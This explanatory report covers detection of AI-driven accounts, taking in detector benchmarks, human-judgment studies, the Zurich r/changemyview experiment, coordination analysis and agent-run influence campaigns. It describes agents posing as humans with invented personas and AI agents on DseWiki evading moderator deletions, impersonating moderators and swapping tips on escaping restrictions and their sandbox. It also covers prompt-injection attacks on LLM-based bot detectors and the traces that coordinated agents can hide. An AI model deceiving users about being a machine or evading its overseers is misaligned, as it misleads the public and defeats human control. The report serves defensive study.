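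In *BotDMM*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of telling humans, traditional bots and LLM-driven bots apart. Their detector uses an account's profile, measures of writing style, follow links, changes in its posts and links over time, and a diagram of each post's meaning, which records who does what to whom regardless of the wording. It scored 88.3%, against 85.6% for the best of 12 rivals, and 86.5% without the diagrams. In a separate two-way test on BotSim-24, it scored 95.4%, which they present as evidence that the method works across platforms. But since the task changed from three categories to two, they presumably retrained the detector on the new data, so the test shows that the method carries over, not that the already trained detector does.

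The LLM-driven bots in the three-way test are composites. Duan and colleagues took 3,000 bot accounts from TwiBot-20, kept their follower counts and settings, and replaced their posts and descriptions with text from Chirper, a social network on which every account is a language model. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a study of Chirper, found that each account's posts were unusually similar to each other, and linked this to the keywords in the account's description. A detector could do well on the composites by recognizing the habits of Chirper accounts, but it might then miss a language model that posts on Twitter.

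The scores from different teams don't agree well enough to rank the detectors. Three teams tested versions of BotRGCN on BotSim-24. Qiao and colleagues reported 90%, Duan and colleagues 84%, and Wang and colleagues between 57% and 69% for three variants. For the text classifier from 2019, Qiao and colleagues reported 51% and Duan and colleagues 85%. The teams divided the data differently and probably set up the detectors differently, which may explain the gaps. They are far larger than the few percentage points by which each new detector beats the last.

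### Unfamiliar models, platforms and operators

The most informative test is to train a detector on one source and try it on another. Trokhymovych and colleagues did this with single messages. They collected real discussions in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, and asked two open models, one small (Gemma 3n) and one large (Qwen3-235B), to write what a particular user would have said at the same point in the same thread. The models received a description of the user and, in half of the cases, some of the user's earlier conversations. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages, which the researchers used to train classifiers that read only the text.

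They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random machine message higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On users whose messages it had not trained on, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.97 per message. The AUC was lower for short messages (0.92 below 50 characters, against 0.99 above 150), for messages from the larger model (0.96, against 0.98 for the smaller one), and for messages that drew on the user's earlier conversations (0.95, against 0.99 for those that did not). In Chinese, the AUC was 0.73.

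They also tested the classifiers on the fox8 data, which none of them had been trained on, and the AUC per message fell to 0.72. Rival classifiers fell much further, one from 0.999 on the kind of text its developers had trained it on to 0.62 on fox8, and another from 0.97 to 0.58. Detectors that need no training and look for statistical regularities scored between 0.54 and 0.59. A near-perfect score on familiar text was therefore almost no guide to how a detector would do on a real network of bots.

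Averaging the scores of all an account's messages recovered most of the loss. One classifier reached 0.989 per account on fox8, and about 0.97 with only 20 messages from each account. This result is the best evidence that text alone can expose real LLM-driven accounts, because the researchers had not trained the classifier on fox8, so it could not have learned that network's quirks.

The gain from averaging follows from simple statistics. Suppose that the scores of human and machine messages form two bell curves of equal width, with centers *d* standard deviations apart. If an account's messages are independent clues, averaging *n* of them gives

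AUC = Φ(d × √n ÷ √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 for one message corresponds to a *d* of about 0.82. With 20 messages, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.995, a little above the measured 0.97. A shortfall is to be expected, because messages from the same account share a topic and a style, so the twentieth adds less than the first.

Under the same assumptions, a moderator could judge single comments with a cutoff that wrongly flags only 1% of human comments. At that cutoff, a detector with an AUC of 0.97 would catch about 63% of machine comments, and one with an AUC of 0.72 would catch about 7%. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow neat bell curves, but the difference is so large that the exact shape of the curves hardly matters.

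Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that the fox8 accounts date from an early stage of the technology and revealed themselves, so the classifiers may struggle much more against current bots. They also advise against automatically banning accounts based on a score.

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested how well bot detection works when a bot's operator tries to evade it. They gave a language model each account's profile and all its tweets and asked whether the account was a bot. On 2,000 accounts from TwiBot-20, half of them bots, Meta's Llama-3-8B got 91% right and Google's Gemma-7B 89%. A third small model, Mistral-7B, got 52% because it labeled almost every account human.

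They then attacked these detectors in two ways. Rewriting the bots' tweets with a language model lowered accuracy by about 10% for Llama and 35% for Gemma. Planting instructions to the detector in an account's text lowered it by up to 48%. Gemma's accuracy fell to about 47% on average, slightly worse than random guessing. Planted instructions only work on detectors built on language models, so they would not affect Botometer, though it could misjudge accounts for other reasons.

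No single defense worked against every attack, so Orenstein and Birman combined several in an ensemble called LSABRE. One group of models checks whether somebody has tampered with an account's text. If they find signs of tampering, a second group adds protective instructions before the detector classifies the account. Attacks had lowered the average accuracy of Llama and Gemma from 90% to 73%. LSABRE raised it to 86%, with a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 13%. That false positive rate is high enough that, in a thread where one commenter in ten is an agent, most of the flagged accounts would belong to humans.

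Orenstein and Birman also chose LSABRE's components by how well they had done against these same types of attack, so an operator who tries a new type might have more success. They have not tested larger models or other platforms. In a poster on the same work, they add that TwiBot-20 may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores measured before any attack.

When the researchers repeated the test without attacks about six months later, Gemma's accuracy had dropped from 89% to 79% and Llama's from 91% to 85%. They suggest that updates to the models may be responsible. But they ran the models on their own computer, and a downloaded model's weights don't change by themselves, so the cause may be in the surrounding software. Llama's drop of about 6 percentage points is more than half of the roughly 10 it lost to the rewriting attack.

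### Who knows which accounts are bots?

Each of these scores compares a detector's answers with labels that someone believes are correct. Reliable labels are scarce for accounts run by language models, and researchers have three ways to get them.

People can examine accounts and label them as bot or human. This worked tolerably for crude bots, but Qiao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which crowd workers recognized fewer than 24% of a newer kind of spam bot. Yang and Menczer thought that even experts could not easily judge a fox8 account by looking at it alone. If labelers miss the most convincing bots, those bots are labeled human in the data, and a detector that catches them is marked wrong.

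Researchers can also collect accounts that accidentally reveal they are bots. These are real accounts, but this method finds only the carelessly run ones. Researchers can instead build their own bots, which makes the labels certain but limits the bots' variety and sophistication to what the researchers can imagine and fund.

Posts labeled as human have also become less reliable, because those collected since 2022 may include chatbot output. Trokhymovych and colleagues used Reddit posts from before November 2018 to avoid this, but concede that their Telegram data, collected in 2025, may include automated accounts. If the human posts are older than the automated ones, however, a detector can succeed by telling old posts from new ones.

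| Data | Accounts or messages that count as LLM-driven | Who the humans are | What else could tell the two groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | 1,140 real accounts, probably one network | Twitter users from before ChatGPT | Cryptocurrency, the year, links to three websites |
| BotSim-24 | 1,000 accounts that existed only in a simulation | Reddit users, 2023 to 2024 | No human replies to bots; profiles written by a model |
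| BotDMM's three-way test | 3,000 older Twitter bots with text from Chirper | Twitter users in TwiBot-20 | Chirper's style against Twitter's |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | Messages that two models wrote in imitation of real users | The same users | Generated messages are shorter and contain fewer links |
| LSABRE | Older Twitter bots, with posts rewritten or added to | Twitter users in TwiBot-20 | Traces of the tampering; possible exposure during the models' training |

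Only the fox8 accounts are real ones that used a language model in the wild. Two of the other datasets started with real bots that ran before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers later changed the bots' text.

Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, tested whether generated bots are a fair substitute for real ones. They generated personas, tweets and interactions for a network of LLM-driven bots, then compared it with data on real bots and humans. The generated bots differed from both in language and network structure. Some of the difference may be because the real bots were older, scripted ones. Even so, a detector trained on generated bots may learn features that real ones don't have, in which case a high score partly measures how unrealistic the generated bots are.

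One response is to make the bots more realistic. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes agents that build a follower network like those of humans, with tight communities loosely connected to each other. Its dataset mixes these bots with humans from TwiBot-20. It should test graph methods better than BotSim-24 does, since those methods depend on the shape of the network. However, the bots are still generated, and the same method could help an operator hide a real bot network.

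### An unknown account in a live thread

A moderator may want to know whether an unfamiliar account is an agent after it has posted only three comments in a discussion of an AI incident. The evidence is perhaps 500 characters of text, a nearly empty profile and a few replies. TRACE-Bot depends mostly on a detailed Twitter profile, which many forums don't have. BotRGCN needs a map of connections among thousands of accounts. Three comments are far fewer than the 20 that text classifiers needed to do well on fox8. A language model could assess the little evidence there is, but the account controls the text it would be judging.

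A benchmark accuracy of 98% means that a detector separated one particular group of bots from one particular group of humans after being trained on examples from both. It doesn't mean the detector has a 98% chance of being right about any given account. The most realistic figure for a single comment is the AUC of 0.72 on fox8, and there are reasons to expect worse. The bots in these tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n and Qwen3-235B, and none used a leading model of 2026. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that text from their larger model was harder to detect, so text from stronger models is probably harder still, although none of these studies tested that.

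A long posting history would be more useful. If an account has left several hundred comments in a consistent style and a text classifier gives most of them high scores, that is decent evidence that a machine wrote them. The moderator still couldn't tell from the text whether a program posted the comments or a person pasted them in, or who decided what they should say, though posting times may help.

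A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. Botometer gave low scores to nearly all of the 1,140 fake accounts in fox8, so anyone relying on it would have taken them for people. A detector is useful for deciding which accounts in a thread to look at more closely, but it can't show that the others are human.

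## Can readers and moderators tell when a commenter is an AI?

Readers and moderators mostly cannot tell when a commenter is an AI. In the best recent test, people who had just chatted with an AI for ten minutes labeled it an AI 32% of the time, and they labeled humans as AIs 28% of the time. Moderators have done little better. For four months, accounts posting AI-written arguments debated members of a large Reddit forum, and its moderators learned of this in 2025 only because the researchers behind the accounts told them.

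### Experiments on spotting an AI

The ten-minute test comes from Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 adults into groups of three for a text chat about a shared task, such as inventing a film plot. In some groups, one or two of the three were agents with ordinary names like Kevin. The agents checked the chat at slightly irregular intervals of about 25 seconds and replied about half the time. They were instructed to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that AI might be present. After the chat, participants labeled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

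Participants labeled 217 of the 685 AI teammates as AI, and 245 of the 887 human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Just over half of the teammates they labeled as AI were human. Participants who knew more about AI did no better, and neither did any age group or level of education. Only 16% of the answers were "Not sure", even though participants did about as well as chance.

The transcripts did contain evidence of which participant was the AI. A statistical model using wording and timing identified the AI in 95% of groups with two humans and one agent, and it did just as well from wording alone. The model had been trained on other groups whose agents were built on the same instructions, an advantage that also inflates the measured accuracy of automatic detectors. The result doesn't show that a program would recognize an unfamiliar agent.

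People do somewhat better when they know they are looking for a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi et al., 2026) describes an earlier online game, Human or Not?, in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats and guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four. People still mistook some models for humans, although the researchers thought that human traces remained identifiable. The experiment had too few people to show how often such mistakes happen.

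Reading a finished discussion is closer to what most forum users do. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit conversations next to AI-written ones on the same topic and asked which was human. Participants chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversations by GPT-4o were easier to spot (66%) than those by Meta's Llama 3 70B (56%), and participants did not reliably do better with longer threads. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human-written news articles from machine-written ones, even when the model was small.

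### Reporting suspicious accounts over several days

Influence operations run many accounts at once, so readers get more chances to notice something odd. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analyzed a five-day experiment on a platform built to resemble Twitter. Recruited Americans had 225 accounts, and bots promoting four causes, including a wealth tax, had 80. To gain influence without alerting an automatic detector, the bots' controller had learned by trial and error when to post, like and follow. The paper does not describe a language model writing the posts, so the experiment tests how well people notice suspicious behavior more than how well they notice machine prose.

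Only 86 of the recruits took an active part. Together they reported 77 accounts as bots, of which 42 were bots and 35 were people. They never reported the other 38 bots. Every report on the first day was wrong. After that their performance leveled off, possibly because nobody told them whether their reports were correct.

Accounts reported more often were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of accounts reported once, 63% of those reported twice and 86% of those reported four times, though only seven accounts were reported four times. People with a master's degree were far worse at spotting bots than people without one. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that they were looking for stereotypes such as poor grammar. However, only 14 participants had no master's degree.

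### The cues people use

*User Strategies for Social Bot Detection* (Tekin, Gough and Toumazatos, 2024), a University of Maryland course paper, reports interviews with five students about how they would recognize a bot. The students mentioned blurry profile photos, basic usernames, advertisements, and language that sounded unnatural or lacked emotion. They felt more confident when they could talk to the account than when they could only read its posts. Tekin and colleagues did not test whether the students were right. Yan and colleagues' participants could not tell the agents from people, even though they talked to them.

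The reasons Yan and colleagues' participants gave help explain the failure. Those who suspected an AI used words like "fast", "quick", "script" and "repeating". People were more likely to label a quick replier as an AI, but the agents were no faster than the humans, and across the whole experiment they were slower. People also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, although the agents were much more conversational than the humans. A more positive tone, a more varied vocabulary and fewer function words (words like "the", "of" and "but") did set the agents apart, but hardly anyone counts function words while reading.

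In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, the participants who did best most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor. Others noticed formality, long-windedness, or an absence of personal stories. These cues were somewhat useful because the researchers had only asked the models to behave like Reddit users. An operator can remove most of them with a few lines of instructions, as Yan and colleagues did when they told their agents to be casual and imperfect. Bad grammar does not help readers identify current models, and blurry photos help them catch only lazy operators.

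Experience does not reliably help people detect AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a test with 284 participants in which none of age, knowledge of language models or frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Loth and colleagues, however, found that people who claimed relevant expertise were more accurate about news. La Gatta and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that long experience of social media may make people overconfident.

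Practice against a known opponent may work better. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live game in which they voted on which player was the AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about a fifth with each round and were about 50% higher on the second day. The pupils learned to ask about the player's body and surroundings. Those are good questions in a shared game, but a forum reader can't check a stranger's answers.

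### Four months on r/changemyview

University of Zurich researchers ran the best-documented test on a real forum without its members' consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind.

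According to the draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), for some posts a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were LLM-driven but did not act without approval.

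The researchers disclosed 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes an archive of 1,532 comments by 33 of these accounts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. In 43% of the archived comments, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

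Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes the prompt behind these biographies. The prompt forbade the model to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona" with past experiences. Readers who trusted a comment because it contained a personal story were therefore relying on something the model was allowed to invent.

According to the draft, forum members "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. That is the researchers' own report, and members had a reason to keep quiet, because the forum's Rule 3 ordinarily discourages accusations against other commenters. The moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of the experiment. The accounts were also hard to notice. They averaged about 46 comments each over four months, and together their comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so a reader would almost never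 have seen two of the accounts in one discussion.

Members often found the comments persuasive. The draft reports that between 9% and 18% earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3% for ordinary commenters. Excluding posts that their authors later deleted reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Willison also questioned the comparison, since debaters who are allowed to invent a life story might beat honest ones whether or not a machine writes for them.

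The moderators learned of the deception when the researchers contacted them on March 17, 2025, after the study had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the community on April 26. Their post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed 13 accounts that were still active. Reddit had removed the other 21, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that he also said Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over.

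A platform can remove an account for looking fake without knowing that a language model writes its posts or that it belongs to a group. Reddit has not explained why it removed the 21 accounts, so the removals are weak evidence that it can detect AI. The moderators' ban on undisclosed AI did not stop an operator who was willing to break it. The operator used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so a similar operator today would probably be at least as hard to notice.

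### What forums do now

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has one of the strictest rules. Its *Guidelines* tell users not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which also bans using a chatbot to polish a comment, even for someone writing in a second language. The site's moderator, who writes as dang, had explained earlier that it had never allowed bots, even before ChatGPT. He had been reluctant to add a written rule because the area was fuzzy and changing quickly, and because the community was handling the problem well. Even with the rule, moderators still have to guess how a comment was written.

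In April 2025, LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, allowed AI-written text that met its quality standards. Weaker text was acceptable if the author labeled it and put it in a collapsible section, or quoted it to discuss AI. This policy is easier to enforce than a ban because moderators can judge quality by reading, but a capable agent could meet the standard without disclosing that it is an AI.

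On English Wikipedia, guidelines adopted in 2025 let editors strike out or collapse talk-page comments that are obviously machine-generated. Limiting the rule to obvious cases protects people from weak accusations but lets careful operators through. Reddit leaves most rules about AI text to its communities, but it prohibits misleading impersonation across the site. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator of r/changemyview said the Zurich accounts had also broken that sitewide rule. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news report that Reddit might start checking users' faces to keep bots out.

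Counts of removed comments would not show how well any of these rules work, because a forum can't count the AI comments it misses. The Zurich case is unusual because the researchers revealed the total number of accounts, of which 21 out of 34 (62%) were removed. But these accounts came from one operator on one site, and some may have been removed for reasons unrelated to AI.

### People accused of being bots

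Readers also mistake people for agents. Suppose that 10 of the 100 commenters in a thread are agents, and that readers judge commenters as accurately as the participants in Yan and colleagues' study judged their teammates. They would identify about 3 of the agents and accuse about 25 of the 90 people. Only 11% of the accused would be agents, compared with 10% if readers picked names at random. Forum readers don't judge every commenter, so they would make fewer accusations, but there is no reason to think those accusations would be more accurate.

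La Gatta and colleagues' participants reported 35 people, which is more direct evidence because the participants chose whom to accuse. Most recruits were inactive and gave others little to report, so a large share of the active ones may have been suspected. Requiring several reports before acting would protect some people, but it would also let a group of annoyed users easily silence someone by reporting them together.

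Hacker News's guidelines discourage the insult "you're a shill", and the site treats the newer "you're a bot" much the same way. Such rules protect innocent commenters but also make it harder for readers to voice a justified suspicion, as they do on r/changemyview.

People who discuss AI are especially likely to be falsely accused of being AI because they often quote it. For example, when Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for a stock ChatGPT phrase, most of the accounts they checked probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. If someone posts a chatbot's alarming answer as evidence, a reader who notices only the machine-written style may dismiss the whole report.

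After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members could still trust that they were not talking to bots. Comments under Retraction Watch's story suggest how that trust erodes. One reader was sure that the members of a close-knit Reddit group about a 15-year-old video game were human. Another advised checking some of them anyway, claiming without evidence that Reddit was "basically 95% bots".

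## Do groups of agents leave traces that single accounts do not?

Groups usually leave extra traces, because an operator who runs many accounts has them do some of the same things. An analyst can look for this shared behavior without deciding whether any one account seems human. It was easy to find when bots followed scripts and posted the same words at the same moment. A language model can give every account its own wording and posting schedule, which weakens the evidence that outsiders can see. Stronger evidence, such as the network addresses that accounts connect from, is usually visible only to the platform.

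University of Zurich researchers ran accounts on r/changemyview that rarely appeared in the same thread as one another, so readers had almost no evidence to link them.

### Linking accounts by shared actions

An analyst looking for coordinated inauthentic behavior first chooses an action that independent people seldom share, such as posting the same link, posting near-identical text, or posting in the same minute. The analyst then connects each pair of accounts that share the action more often than chance would explain. Accounts run by one operator tend to form a dense cluster in the resulting network, with nearly every account connected to nearly every other.

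Suppose that people posted 200 different links during a month of argument about an AI incident, and that five accounts, A to E, posted ten each. If two of the accounts picked their links at random, they would have on average

10 × 10 ÷ 200 = 0.5

links in common. The chance that they would have exactly *m* in common is

C(10, *m*) × C(190, 10 − *m*) ÷ C(200, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Adding up the chances for *m* and every larger number shows how often luck alone would produce an overlap that big.

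| Pair | Links in common | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 1 in 2 million |
| A and C | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| B and C | 4 | 1 in 1,700 |
| C and D | 2 | 1 in 12 |
| D and E | 1 | 2 in 5 |
| Each of the other five pairs | 0 | Certain |

An analyst who keeps only the pairs that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries is left with A–B, A–C and B–C. A, B and C are the cluster to examine because all three are connected to each other, while only three of the ten possible pairs among the five accounts are connected.

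The same cutoff would be too loose for a large debate. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, and about 290 of them would pass by chance, so the analyst has to tighten the cutoff or look only at clusters too large and dense to be accidents. People also don't pick links at random, and if everyone is quoting the same three news stories, everyone looks connected. To correct for this, the analyst can give rare links more weight, or shuffle who posted what many times, keeping each account's number of posts and each link's popularity the same, and see how much overlap is left.

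Yang and Menczer used a simple version of this method to find most of the fox8 network. They collected all the accounts that linked to the same three websites. This worked because the operator wanted to send people to those sites, and rewording the posts would not have hidden the links.

Accounts can form a cluster without hiding anything. A, B and C could be members of a campaign group who read the same newsletter and say so in their profiles. To call their behavior inauthentic, the analyst needs evidence that they are concealing the link, for instance by posing as strangers to one another.

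The calculation is also less reliable for AI agents, because it assumes that unconnected accounts make independent choices, and copies of one model tend to make similar ones. If two strangers each run an OpenClaw agent on the same model with the default instruction files, the agents might well cite the same pages in similar phrases, which would make them look like a cluster with one operator.

### When every agent writes its own posts

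Scripted fake accounts repeat themselves, which helped researchers and platforms find them. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI-run operations have eroded this advantage. The University of British Columbia's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, describes groups of AI personas that coordinate, adapt in real time and join online communities. The researchers worry less about false content than about "synthetic consensus", a false impression that everybody agrees.

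Agents in a group can make the same claim without producing near-identical text. One might write, "The lab's own log shows the agent never left the test environment," and another, "If you read the log, it stayed inside the sandbox the whole time." These sentences have no two consecutive words in common. A program that compared meanings would match them, but it would also match posts by real people who had read the log and come to the same conclusion.

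Shared links are also weaker evidence when agents search separately. Suppose the operator of A, B and C tells three agents to argue that the incident was a hoax and lets each one find its own sources. If each pair then shares two links instead of four to six, it looks no more suspicious than C and D. One innocent pair in twelve shares that many links, which is about 41,000 pairs among 1,000 accounts.

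The same formula applies to timing. Two accounts that each post ten times a day at random will post in the same minute about twice a month by chance (10 × 10 ÷ 1,440 minutes × 30 days), while two bots on a shared script might do so ten times a day. Agents will coincide no more often than chance if their operator thinks to wake them at different times. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, and the gaps of about 12 seconds between them were a sign of coordination.

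| Trace | What happens when each agent writes and schedules its own posts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical text | Mostly disappears | Anyone |
| Posts in the same minute | Disappears if the schedules vary | Anyone |
| The same links | Weakens, unless the aim is to promote a particular site | Anyone |
| Boosting one another's posts | Survives if the agents do it often | Usually anyone |
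| The same person, thread or website as a target | Survives, because the target is the point of the campaign | Anyone |
| Accounts opened or bought together | Survives unless the operator spreads this out | Partly public; the platform sees more |
| Shared network addresses or devices | Survives unless the operator disguises them | Usually only the platform |

These entries are inferred from how agents work, not measured. The best illustration of a shared target is the AISI exercise, in which Mythos 5 created several identities and used them all to press one maintainer for the same thing. Using different names and prose could not hide the shared target. But this is also the trace that innocent people are most likely to leave, since a controversial maintainer or a shocking incident attracts many real critics at once.

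Agents may boost one another even without a script. AI CERTs, a training company, describes a simulation by researchers at the University of Southern California in which dozens of agents amplified a coordinated message. The agents needed only an instruction along the lines of "support candidate A" and worked out a strategy themselves. This is a secondhand summary of a simulation, so it is weak evidence about real campaigns. If real agents behave the same way, though, investigators could count their reposts and replies to one another.

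An analyst could also combine weak traces. Suppose that two accounts share some links, targets and active hours, and that each of these coincidences occurs in one in twelve innocent pairs. If the coincidences were independent, all three would occur together in about one innocent pair in 1,700. The real rate must be a good deal higher, because people in the same country who care about the same subject tend to share all three. An analyst can only find out how much higher by studying accounts known to be innocent.

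*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* proposes that platforms run swarm-detection dashboards continuously and hold stress tests with simulated swarms before elections. It also calls for watermarks on AI output and a UN-backed observatory for influence operations. Platforms are the right ones to run the dashboards because they hold the addresses and device records. The stress tests would have the same weakness as detectors trained on generated bots, since real operators may not behave like the simulation.

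### Campaigns that agents ran

In September 2026 The New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which agents did nearly all of the work. Anadolu Agency's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* both summarize the investigation and attribute much of it to unnamed US officials. Hundreds of agents, built on Chinese models that anyone can download, opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. They filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events and coordinated their messages. The officials and researchers considered this one of the first known campaigns of this kind.

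The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities. They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticized the Republican Party. According to Anadolu Agency, the AI-generated accounts had nearly 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of the year. Some of those followers may have been fake accounts themselves, and the count doesn't show how many people read or believed the posts.

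US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian operations to state-backed groups, but neither summary explains how. Posts alone could hardly identify a government, so the investigators probably had evidence that the public can't see, such as network records or intelligence.

Two other campaigns came from private Israeli companies. One company, IntelEye, used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to publish content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company does not run influence campaigns and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse such models. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement. Anadolu Agency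 reports thousands of accounts, which could be the number bought, while The Jerusalem Post reports roughly 1,000 in operation.

Anadolu Agency also reports that the campaigns were relatively crude but mattered because they showed what publicly available systems can now automate. However, investigators are most likely to catch crude campaigns, so these cases are weak evidence about the ones they missed. Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

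There is also evidence that such campaigns are still unusual. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that tracks foreign propaganda, reports that posting by fake Russian and Chinese accounts fell by half between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts active on X throughout, and the company thinks their operators are probably using AI to improve content, not to produce more of it or to open new accounts. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, found instead that AI had increased the speed and scale of production in the campaigns it covered. The two may be describing different campaigns. Two Six can also count only the accounts it has recognized as fake, so its totals would miss a group of agents that blended in.

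In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published by Lawfare, DiResta (2026) describes propagandists' use of language models. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such material but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

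The accounts in the Times investigation posted about politics, but a Chinese operation came closer to the debate about AI by using ChatGPT to try to stir up American anger over data centers. Wolens (2026) reports in PC Gamer that OpenAI, which uncovered the operation, judged its impact negligible. He also notes that politicians who favor data centers were already blaming opposition to AI on foreign interference, and that reports like OpenAI's would help them whatever the reports concluded. A campaign that persuaded nobody could therefore still discredit real people who held the same view.

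### The agents on DseWiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found the largest group of agents that outsiders have discovered on a public website, with about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions whose answers they had to look up on the web. They used the wiki to pool their answers and swap advice on getting around their restrictions, not to persuade anyone.

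The researchers began looking for agents after about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of the search. One of their methods was to ask Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software such agents might be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second program it named was UseModWiki. DseWiki appears to run on a version of that program. Reuters dates the discovery to late August, two months after most of the activity had ended.

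DseWiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. Agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and anyone looking at the right page could spot them without a bot detector. Nearly all recent contributors were agents, so almost any way of flagging accounts would have been precise. The same methods would be much less precise on a busy forum, where a few agents write among thousands of people.

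The wiki's moderator noticed the edits on June 2 and began to delete them. On June 19 an agent worked out that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. Other agents impersonated the site's moderators. The edits stopped abruptly on June 22, a day after the first visit from network addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI, and resumed only briefly on July 1 and 2. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had found the message board and stepped in.

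News reports give several totals for the number of posts, and most of them are compatible. The figure of about 18,000 posts covers several sites, although ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* attributes them all to DseWiki. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone, which is consistent with the nearly 17,000 in the analysis of network addresses. Willison's count of 13,000 covers a single week. All of these totals may be slightly low, because DseWiki keeps a permanent copy only of edits longer than 64 characters.

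The number of agents is much less certain. An Ars Technica story, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, reports that they signed their posts with 3,700 names they chose themselves over six weeks, or about one name for every five posts. One agent could use several names, and several agents could share one, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700.

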